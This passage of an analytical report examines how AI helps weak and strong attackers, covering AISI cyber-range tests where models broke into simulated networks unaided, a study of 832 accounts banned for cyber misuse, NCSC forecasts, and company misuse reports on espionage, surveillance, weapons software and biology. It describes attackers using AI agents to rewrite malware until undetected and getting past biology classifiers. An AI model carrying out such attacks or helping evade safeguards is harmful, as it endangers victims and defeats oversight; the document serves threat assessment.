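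Trials like Active Site's are harder to staff than to fund. Writing for METR, Righetti puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, comparable to that of developing a leading set of biology test questions. Four people worked on it for more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was under way. Righetti proposes a new trial about every six months, with simpler tests for each model in between, and wants developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

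He also thinks researchers should start testing designs for expert trials now. Success is harder to define when a team is trying to make something new than when it follows an established method. Researchers could use a harmless research problem like OpenAI and Ginkgo's, giving some teams AI and others only their usual tools. Active Site has suggested extending its method to PhD students and to biological design tools. Dangerous applications would need much stricter oversight, and researchers might have to keep some results secret.

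## Cyber attacks: whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more

In a cyber attack, unlike in laboratory biology, a model can do much of the work itself, and researchers can legally let it attack a complete simulated network. These tests show that models became much better at hacking during 2026. It is harder to tell which attackers benefit most, because most of the tests involve no human attacker.

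### Where attacks used to get stuck

An attack on an organisation's network usually has five stages, and before AI each had its own obstacles.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Researches organisations and looks for exposed systems | Labour |
| Getting in | Deceives an employee, uses a stolen password or exploits a software flaw | Labour for deception; skill or money for a flaw nobody else knows |
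| Preparing tools | Writes or buys malicious software and hides it from security programs | Skill or money |
| Moving through the network | Goes from the first machine to more valuable ones | Skill and quick judgement |
| Using the access | Steals data, locks files for ransom or sabotages equipment | Labour to sort stolen data; specialist knowledge for sabotage |

Money can replace skill more easily in cyber attacks than in biological ones. Criminals sell stolen passwords, malicious software and access to networks they have already broken into, so a beginner with some money can skip the hardest stages. But sabotaging a power station also requires an understanding of industrial equipment. Murray and colleagues left such attacks by hobbyists out of their risk model because they considered them too unrealistic.

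A weak attacker may be able to write a convincing email but not know what to do once inside a network. AI would help such an attacker if it guided them through the remaining stages of the attack. It would help strong attackers, such as a state's hackers, if it let them enter networks they had never been able to breach, or find unknown flaws faster than software makers could fix them.

### How much models improved in 2026

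On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic gave a few major technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. The programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

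Some people suspected hype. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored similarly on several hacking tests, and its release had caused no catastrophe. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, treating the ability to find a software flaw separately from the ability to write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw.

Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two had looked similar partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview and both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

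The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, which had already been heavily checked, including with several AI tools, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that the model was probably better mainly at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

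Software makers disclose many flaws when they fix them, but a less skilled attacker often can't turn that information into a working exploit. A model that is better at writing exploits therefore removes an obstacle for weaker attackers. Strong attackers can already write exploits, so they have more to gain from a model that finds flaws nobody else knows about.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into and take over without human help. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on such multi-step attacks. In three of ten attempts, the model also completed a second range, Cooling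 Tower, which no other model had completed.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

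The attacks were also cheap. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company in some ways. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and the network had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. The results therefore don't show whether a model could avoid detection or do lasting damage in a live network.

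### Who gains when a model works alone

AISI's specialists set up the models and gave them their goal, so the range tests don't show how a novice or a professional hacker would do with the same model. But they suggest why the answer may depend on the target. If a model can break into a network by itself, a user gains roughly the difference between the model's success rate and their own, so an expert, who could often have succeeded anyway, gains less than a novice. If the model can't break in by itself, perhaps only someone skilled enough to correct it would gain much.

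Here is an example with invented success rates.

| Network | Model alone | Novice, without and with AI | Expert, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | 95% | 1% → 95% | 60% → 97% |
| Well-defended ministry | 1% | 0% → 1% | 5% → 20% |

Against the company, the novice gains 94 percentage points and the expert 37. Against the ministry, the novice gains one point and the expert 15. The same model therefore helps novices more against ordinary targets and experts more against difficult ones. As models improve, more networks become like the company's, and experts' advantage over novices shrinks.

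Most small attackers could afford $168 per network. Their main obstacle would be getting a capable model without working safeguards. A major state can build such a model or try to steal one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to reach comparable hacking ability in 2027, so this obstacle may not last long.

### What 832 banned accounts did

Evidence about real attackers comes from the companies whose models they use. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify and matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

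They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional equations for cyber risk reflect whether an attack is likely to succeed, and they multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that someone who had built working malicious software would still score highly if no victim was known. The score shows how worrying an account is and does not predict whether its attack would succeed.

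Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, mainly malicious software, and 65% to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (going from one machine to another inside a network). These 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap may come from the scoring method, which gives techniques such as lateral movement a high weight.

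The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the increase. But Guru and colleagues also saw more attackers with low or moderate skill using Claude during live break-ins, not just to prepare for them. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI is making less skilled attackers more capable.

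Technical skill was a poor predictor of risk. It had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for only about 8% of its variation. The number of techniques an attacker used was about as poor a predictor.

Guru and colleagues think the most dangerous attackers now stand out because they use orchestration, which means connecting a model to hacking tools so that it can carry out successive stages of an attack and choose each next step itself. Their main example is a state-sponsored espionage group that received the maximum score of 100. The group used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used at least as many, but the group had Claude run most of the operation instead of asking it for advice.

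The argument is plausible, but it depends mostly on that one group. Guru and colleagues showed that skill is a weak predictor, but they did not measure orchestration across all 832 accounts, so they have not shown that it is a strong one. Building an orchestration system also takes skill, at least until someone packages it for others to use. Guru and colleagues expect that low-skilled attackers will be able to run expert-level systems, which would make the least skilled attackers considerably more capable.

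The weak correlation also does not show that novices and experts gain equally from AI, because the study has no baseline for what each attacker could have done without Claude. A novice and a professional might receive similar scores for asking for the same program, although the professional could have written it without help in an afternoon. The study also misses people who used other companies' models, or who hid their purpose well enough to keep their accounts. Those people may be more skilled than the ones Anthropic caught.

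### British assessments by attacker class

In January 2024 the NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, forecast how much AI would help three classes of attacker over the next two years. The table summarises the forecasts, which appeared in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. On the NCSC's scale, "uplift" falls between "moderate uplift" and "significant uplift".

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less skilled criminals, hackers for hire, activists |
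|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malicious software and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

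The NCSC expected the least skilled attackers to gain most from AI at the start of an attack. It thought the strongest states were best placed to develop advanced malicious software, because they might own enough high-quality examples to train a model on. AI could therefore make both the weakest and the strongest attackers more capable, at different stages. Less skilled attackers started "from a low base", so even a significant gain could leave them far behind more skilled ones.

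The NCSC's next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), kept much of this pattern. It predicted that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. Most other groups would adapt commercial or open-source models. Skilled criminals would probably get around the models' safeguards and sell AI tools as a service, so novices would benefit indirectly.

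Some of these forecasts now look doubtful. The 2025 assessment considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. But a year before the end of 2027, two models attacked Zero Energy from start to finish without human help, although it was only a simulation without defenders. The 2024 forecast was that novices would get no help with lateral movement, but general models can now do that work themselves.

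The NCSC has since published a further assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to let attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but probably not to change their goals. If so, criminal gangs would commit more of the same crimes, and states would spy more and prepare more sabotage.

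States already carry out many of the most serious attacks. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said hostile states were behind three-quarters of the attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure over the past year. That figure covers only infrastructure, which states target more than most criminals do. It indicates who poses most of the total danger to hospitals and power supplies, but it doesn't measure how much AI adds to the danger from each kind of attacker.

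After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC concentrated on which organisations were exposed. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC thought the latest models could possibly, and perhaps probably, break into some British company networks, particularly those without basic protections, but that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks. The NCSC can draw on classified intelligence that researchers lack, but its ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and outsiders can't check its reasoning.

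### A risk model with nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues tried to quantify the same comparison in a risk model published in December 2025. Its nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs, through data theft and ransomware by criminals, to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by a leading state. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the target, to test whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

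For each scenario, they estimated the yearly economic damage without useful AI. They then asked how each term in the calculation would change if every attacker had unrestricted access to a model that could complete particular hacking tasks from two existing tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, they ran many simulations to combine the estimates and their uncertainty into a range of yearly losses.

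AI at its late-2025 ability level increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and the expected damage rose significantly further if a model could do every task in both tests. But AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. It helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code there, and causing the final damage.

The lack of a pattern is weak evidence that the two groups gain equally. Human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues invited 43 specialists, and nine took part in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, they used an AI model to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. Any comparison between weak and strong attackers therefore depends on the simulated experts' estimates.

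In the one scenario that both simulated and human experts assessed, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high. If AI helps weak attackers mainly by increasing their number and letting each attack more often, the model could leave out much of that effect.

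The results also depend on the choice of scenarios and units. Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. They measured all harm in dollars, which works well for ransomware, but stolen military secrets are hard to price. Their "current" model is also out of date. It could do 55% of the tasks in Cybench, whereas Mythos Preview had almost reached the maximum score by April 2026. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

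### Whether defenders gain as much

The same abilities help defenders, who can find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, said leading AI models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Large software makers also have their own source code and, for now, early access to the strongest models, so they may well gain as much as attackers do. But only one of the tests that Epoch AI combined is explicitly about defence, so researchers know much more about how well models attack than about how well they defend.

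Finding a flaw protects people only once they install the fix. Publishing the fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and the NCSC said in 2025 that the time from disclosure to exploitation had already shrunk to days.

Finding flaws faster can leave an organisation worse off if it is slow to install fixes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose software makers publish ten serious flaws a year in the programs a company uses. The company installs each fix after 30 days, and attackers need 10 days to write an exploit. Each flaw leaves the company exposed for 20 days, or 200 days in total if each flaw counts separately. If AI triples the number of flaws found and lets attackers write an exploit in one day, the total rises to 870 days. If the company also starts installing fixes in two days, the total falls to 30.

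In December the NCSC advised organisations to fix their internet-facing systems within hours. Many can't, partly because hospitals and factories often depend on old equipment whose makers no longer supply fixes. Horne expects that by 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in such equipment on a large scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In its 2025 assessment the NCSC predicted a divide between systems that keep up with AI and a large number that do not.

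The gap between well-defended and poorly defended organisations favours weak attackers. A criminal after money can attack whoever is least protected, so improvements at the best-defended organisations hardly affect him. A spy usually needs information from a particular ministry or company, which is more likely to have good defences.

Faster patching hurts different attackers depending on which part of the process speeds up. Installing published fixes faster mainly hurts less skilled attackers, because they rely on known flaws and ready-made exploits. States use known flaws too, but they have other ways to break in. Finding unknown flaws faster mainly hurts states and the companies that sell them exploits, because each discovery can make a secret exploit useless. Project Glasswing may therefore have hurt strong attackers more, at least in the software it covered. Patching does little against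 deception and stolen passwords, which both weak and strong attackers can use.

### How to measure who gains most

Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite work from 2024 that included trials measuring how much AI helps people with hacking. The trials used capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into specially prepared systems to find a hidden piece of text. The models of that time could not have completed an AISI range, so the trials can't show who gains most from the models of late 2026.

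A new trial could be much more realistic than any in biology, because people can legally carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. Researchers could copy the design of the biology trial described earlier, recruiting beginners, professional security testers and elite teams and giving AI to a random half of each group. Every group would attack the same networks, from a small company's to one as well protected as a ministry's, while human defenders watched. Researchers could also run the model alone to measure how much each group's skill still added.

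The trial would have to record whether each break-in was detected, as well as its success, time and cost, because AI might help an expert mainly by making a break-in harder to notice. Researchers should also run the trial both with and without the model's safeguards. If the safeguards stop beginners but not experts, the public version of a model may help strong attackers more, even if the unrestricted version helps weak ones more.

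If 20% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it, researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if each person attacked several networks. Security testers are far easier to recruit than virologists, but there are few elite teams, and the best work for governments that might not want to reveal what those teams can do.

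Even a good trial would measure only what people can do, not how many would attack. To measure that, researchers would need yearly counts of real break-ins, sorted by the attacker's skill and backing and by how well the victim was protected. A rise in complete attacks by people with no previous record would suggest that weak attackers were becoming more capable. More break-ins at well-protected organisations, or more use of previously unknown flaws, would suggest that strong attackers were becoming more capable.

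AI companies can see what a suspected attacker asked for, but often can't see what happened afterwards. Victims and investigators see the damage, but seldom know whether the attacker used AI. Matching the two sets of records would show which attacks used AI and at what stage. Comparing the same groups' attacks before and after they adopted AI would then give at least a rough measure of how much it helped them.

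## Who has been found misusing AI

Several AI companies now publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. These operations included cyber attacks, biological research, surveillance, work on conventional weapons, propaganda and fraud. Nearly all used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude, not the stronger Fable and Mythos models.

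Anthropic chose these cases because they were new or serious, so the number of each kind is weak evidence of how common that kind is. The cases are more useful as examples of what different attackers can do. The table sorts the main cases outside biology.

| Attacker | Who | What they used Claude for | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked | Suspected Russian espionage group | Spying on more than 20 organisations | Stole official email, identity records and drone software |
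| State-linked | Two Iranian security units | Building tools to identify and profile citizens | One claims to have profiled 6,388 people in a year |
| Criminal | Suspected members of the ShinyHunters collective | Breaking into companies and sorting stolen data | Stole millions of payment card records |
| Criminal | Chinese app studio | Running 4,700 fake characters on dating apps | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
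| Contractor | Consultant in Mali | Building a national phone surveillance system | The system is in place |
| Contractor | Probable contractor for Chinese state security | Finding and recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria | Unknown |
| Individual | French-speaking activist | Attacking 42 political and related organisations | Got into at least 14 |
| Unclear | Group in Hunan, China, including two students | Hacking and searching for software flaws | Found several unknown flaws |
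| Unclear | Weapons cell in northern Yemen | Writing guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test launch apparently failed |

The Hunan group shows how hard it can be to tell state hackers from criminals. Two members were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group collected foreign military documents of the kind an intelligence service would want, which suggests a government customer. But when its members took part in break-ins themselves, the victims were all Chinese. They could have been working for the state, hoping to, or combining state work with private crime.

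### Spies, thieves and a lone activist

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign with little human help. Ten months later, Anthropic reported that the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One reason is that anyone can now download software that runs a team of AI hacking agents. A state may have had the method first, with criminals and individuals getting it within a year.

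The Russian-linked operation was the most ambitious of the new espionage cases. Anthropic's evidence fits public reports connecting it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The targets included ministries, embassies and makers of military drones, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers also took more than 300,000 identity records from a government agency in North Africa. They used AI at every stage, from researching victims to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected their malicious software, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. Defenders rely on each new detection to slow attackers down, and automation removes much of that delay.

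The ShinyHunters suspects did damage on a similar scale. They steal companies' data and threaten to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, and at an airline they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. After breaking into one software supplier, they took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then gathered login tokens for more than 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

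The French-speaking activist worked alone, attacking European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including records of people's political opinions. The activist then combined stolen material with tens of millions of records from older leaks and built a dark web search service where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

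Anthropic concludes that state and non-state attackers now differ mainly in their goals, not their sophistication. The cases support part of this claim. An individual and a loose criminal group built their own tools, attacked many victims at once and processed more data than they could have read. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have needed many skilled people even a year earlier.

However, an attacker with few resources may still be skilled. Neither case clearly shows that a beginner can now hack like a professional, because the ShinyHunters collective was already known for large thefts and nobody has shown what the activist could have done without Claude. The cases do show that AI can replace many of the staff a capable attacker would otherwise need.

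The targets also differed. The criminals could take whatever they found exposed, and the activist could move on after failing at most of the 42 organisations. The Russian group wanted particular officials and particular drone technology, and it reached some of them indirectly, through companies that run hotel internet services. None of the published cases shows a small attacker getting into a target as well protected as a defence ministry. A state may also avoid using its best methods on an American company's servers. If so, Anthropic sees most of what the activist can do but only part of what Russian intelligence can do, and the published cases understate the difference in ability between them.

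Anthropic makes a narrower claim that the evidence supports better, which is that AI reduces the effort each attack takes and leaves the possible reward largely unchanged, so victims who were once not worth attacking now are. In the formula for comparing attackers, this raises the number of attempts more than the harm from each success. The attacks mostly relied on stolen passwords, deception and unpatched software, and a human directed every step of several of the most serious ones. People who think the danger is overstated can fairly say that AI did not create a new kind of attack, but one group still stole data belonging to the customers of 200 companies.

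One criminal group also tried to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways in, all of which failed. The case shows that criminals already seek access to the most capable models. It doesn't contradict Google's view that attackers without great resources are unlikely to steal a model, because the group wanted to use the model rather than copy it, and did not succeed.

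### Working scientists, not novices

Anthropic's five biology cases all involve working scientists rather than novices, and four have a stated link to a government or an army. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

| Institution | Purpose of the work | What the biological classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Military research institute | Funding for research on altering a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the requests |
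| Research group outside the United States | Studying how bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| State-associated infectious disease laboratory | Funding for research on how poxviruses resist immune defences | Let it through |
| State-supported research programme | Developing painkillers and other drugs from venom | Largely let it through |
| National public research programme | Redesigning toxins, mostly for medical uses | Largely let it through |

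The amount of help varied greatly. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judges that the weak models involved mainly saved clerical effort and gave limited help with planning. Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted the whole poxvirus application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis. A trained virologist could presumably have written such an application without AI, so the model probably mainly saved time. Anthropic was assessing its own product in both cases, and there was no comparison group.

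Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the results could be used for harm as well as good.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that it is impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research in these cases had to a weapons programme. The diseases involved are public health problems in parts of the world, so scientists have good reason to study them. Militaries, including that of the US, also study infectious diseases to protect their own troops. To judge a project, Koblentz would want to know the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, who paid for the work, and whether there was other evidence that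 the country had an active weapons programme.

Several of the scientists had hidden who or where they were. Koblentz accepts that such secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but says it can also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers and lived in a country where Anthropic does not offer them. An anonymous specialist made the same point to Gounder. One researcher asked Claude to keep the names of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports. A regional ban explains that request less easily, but the request could still reflect ordinary secrecy about unpublished or commercially valuable work.

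According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's investigators, told *The New York Times* that the company did not know whether the military institute intended to make a weapon. But he said the company found such research at a military institution concerning. Anthropic compares the difficulty of judging the institute's intent to the case of Biopreparat, where most of the staff did not know the organisation's aim.

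These cases are the best public evidence so far that biologists with state backing want American AI models and will go to some trouble to use them. Until now, critics worried about state programmes have mostly had to point to what such programmes might do with AI. But the cases don't show that anyone has used AI to advance a biological weapon, or how much AI would add if someone did.

The absence of novices is weak evidence that the danger is much smaller than Righetti estimates, because finding none would be unsurprising even if the estimates are right. By those estimates, about 0.6 science and engineering graduates a year worldwide would try to make a virus to start an epidemic, or about 1.2 if AI doubled the rate. Even at the doubled rate, if all of them used Claude and Anthropic caught every one, nine months of records would contain about one.

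### Why the classifier let much of the work through

Anthropic designed its biological classifier to keep novices from getting information that would enable them to obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic says the classifier worked well for that purpose. It blocked the military institute's request and kept the bird flu researcher from using the more capable models.

The other three projects fell largely outside the purpose. The venom and toxin research concerned new compounds rather than known weapons, and none of the compounds could spread from person to person. The poxvirus application proposed to weaken a virus, which is a common step towards a vaccine. The same knowledge could help someone keep a virus dangerous, but the application itself was for something beneficial.

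Misuse by experts is also harder to recognise than misuse by novices. A toxin specialist wants help analysing data, designing a molecule or writing a report, and so do thousands of drug researchers. The important difference is what the scientist will do with the result, and the request given to a classifier may not include that information.

A classifier meant to stop weapons scientists could block far more legitimate ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 scientists use a model for toxin research and ten of them are working on a weapon. A classifier that blocked nine of those ten, and wrongly blocked only 5% of the other scientists, would block about 500 legitimate ones. Fewer than one in fifty of the people it blocked would be dangerous. A real classifier would probably do worse, because a weapons scientist and a drug researcher may send identical requests.

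Anthropic has concluded that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such fields. It has restricted biology more broadly in newer models such as Fable 5, and these restrictions also affect legitimate scientists. For the most capable biological work, it thinks the only safe approach is to limit access to users whose identity and institution it has checked, although a state could still pass these checks by sending a genuine scientist.

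Press coverage has not clearly distinguished finding these users from stopping them. The summary of Gounder's article says Anthropic blocked five chats, but the classifier let much of the work proceed, and Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating them. Bans don't always last, and a safeguard that was adequate for keeping instructions from beginners did not keep one determined group of professionals away for long. The operator of the service that the military institute's scientists used returned within days, and Claude later helped to edit papers from the same line of research.

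### Surveillance by governments and their suppliers

A single consultant in Bamako used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The system can collect calls and messages, infer secret meetings and write a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order before anyone can disclose certain records, but at the consultant's request, the system writes dossiers without requiring one. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented the detention and abduction of opposition figures and journalists by Malian security services.

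In Iran, two linked security units used Claude to analyse data and write software. One examined about 155,000 posts on X and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other built a browser extension that secretly collected the identities of social media users. Both units fed data into a central system that stores each person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. Anthropic says Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often helped write the surveillance software.

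The Chinese cases involved police, state security offices and probable contractors. One office monitored Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Taiwanese Christian and Falun Gong figures across Asia, using AI that let a single operator do the work of a team. A police academy student used Claude to produce guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. A state security bureau wrote its own manual on using AI for such work. The operator who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria did not speak Arabic and relied on Claude to converse in it.

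Klein told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without changing whom governments target, The Next Web reports. This supports one part of Forethought's argument about coups, that AI can replace people whose cooperation a ruler would otherwise need. A national surveillance system would once have needed a team of engineers, but one consultant did much of the work for Mali. None of these cases comes close to a seizure of power, and each government already had people willing to do the work.

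None of the surveillance cases involves a Western government. Western agencies may behave better, but Anthropic would also have trouble detecting their misuse because it can't observe what its US government customers do with Claude. The Iranian and Chinese offices had no agreement with Anthropic, so their use broke the rules from the start. These cases are good evidence that governments use commercial AI for repression, but they can't establish which governments do so most.

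### Software for conventional weapons

Six of the cases concern conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Few company safety rules set capability thresholds for such weapons, but the evidence that people have used AI to work on them is at least as clear as it is for biology. People wrote software, connected it to hardware and, in one case, launched something.

The Yemeni cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic one. It used several copies of Claude, with one writing code, one doing research and another checking the code. Within hours of the apparent failure of its rocket test, the cell asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had put a working weapon into service. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests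 but not all, and the cell already had simulation software that runs without Claude.

In Russia, a small group that Anthropic thinks were freelancers, not state employees, set out to build a swarm of attack drones. They designed software to let the drones choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. They claimed government and military funding, which Anthropic could not verify. In the other Russian case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to seek goods with both civilian and military uses through intermediaries in other countries.

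One Chinese user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to protect ships from torpedoes. Another, whom Anthropic links to military research institutions, wrote software for deciding which radars and air defences to suppress first and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A third compiled public information about American microwave weapons for senior officials.

These cases support Hersman and Nelson's complaint that pandemic viruses have drawn attention away from other weapons, and the view that people with some expertise benefit from AI first. Anthropic found that the people developing weapons already had the hardware and knew how to use it, and used Claude to write software they would otherwise have needed engineers for. A beginner without a rocket or a drone would have gained little from the same code. Anthropic has since added classifiers for explosives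 and weapons development, but a legitimate drone company and an illegitimate one may ask for very similar things.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft report

Other companies describe similar attackers but emphasise different things. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described people who added AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. One example was a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) found that attackers still typically combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used several AI models for different tasks. The full version of that report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages in better English.

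Anthropic described a larger role for AI, with agents running large parts of many operations. Models improved a great deal between February and September, which may explain much of the difference. The two companies may also have different users, since Claude is especially popular with programmers, or they may have chosen different cases to publish.

Three of OpenAI's later reports concern propaganda. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that blamed AI data centres for families' rising electricity bills. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an elaborate fake think tank that seems to have reached few people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes another Russian front organisation,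 in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Anthropic also found that most of the propaganda it uncovered had little or no real audience, except where state broadcasters carried it. The doubters can cite these cases as examples of AI producing a great deal of material without much effect.

Google has a wider view of hacking, because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for the victims. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that attackers were moving from early experiments to using AI on an "industrial scale". According to CyberInsider, the September edition describes a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. The headline of Townsend's (2026) summary of that edition, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google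 Warns*, closely matches Anthropic's claim about the shrinking gap. But Google found state-sponsored groups automating their attacks too. In November the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* again described attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of agents that work on their own.

Microsoft (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, stresses that AI speeds up both attack and defence and has shortened the cycle between them from days to minutes. Microsoft's examples of change include the automation of ransomware attacks (Geller, 2026, *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*).

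Anthropic and Google each report that AI is helping both criminals and states. Their evidence is partly different, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to one company's users. However, all four companies sell AI, and Google and Microsoft also sell security products, so each gains something from describing attackers as formidable and itself as vigilant. For biology, there are no reports from different companies to compare. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its own products for biological weapons.

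### What the records leave out

Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse". Choosing notable cases can badly distort the apparent mix of attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 petty criminals and 50 state teams misuse a model in a year. If the company describes 1% of the criminals and 20% of the state teams, its report will contain ten of each, although there are twenty times as many criminals. The study of 832 banned accounts avoids some of this problem because it covers many more people.

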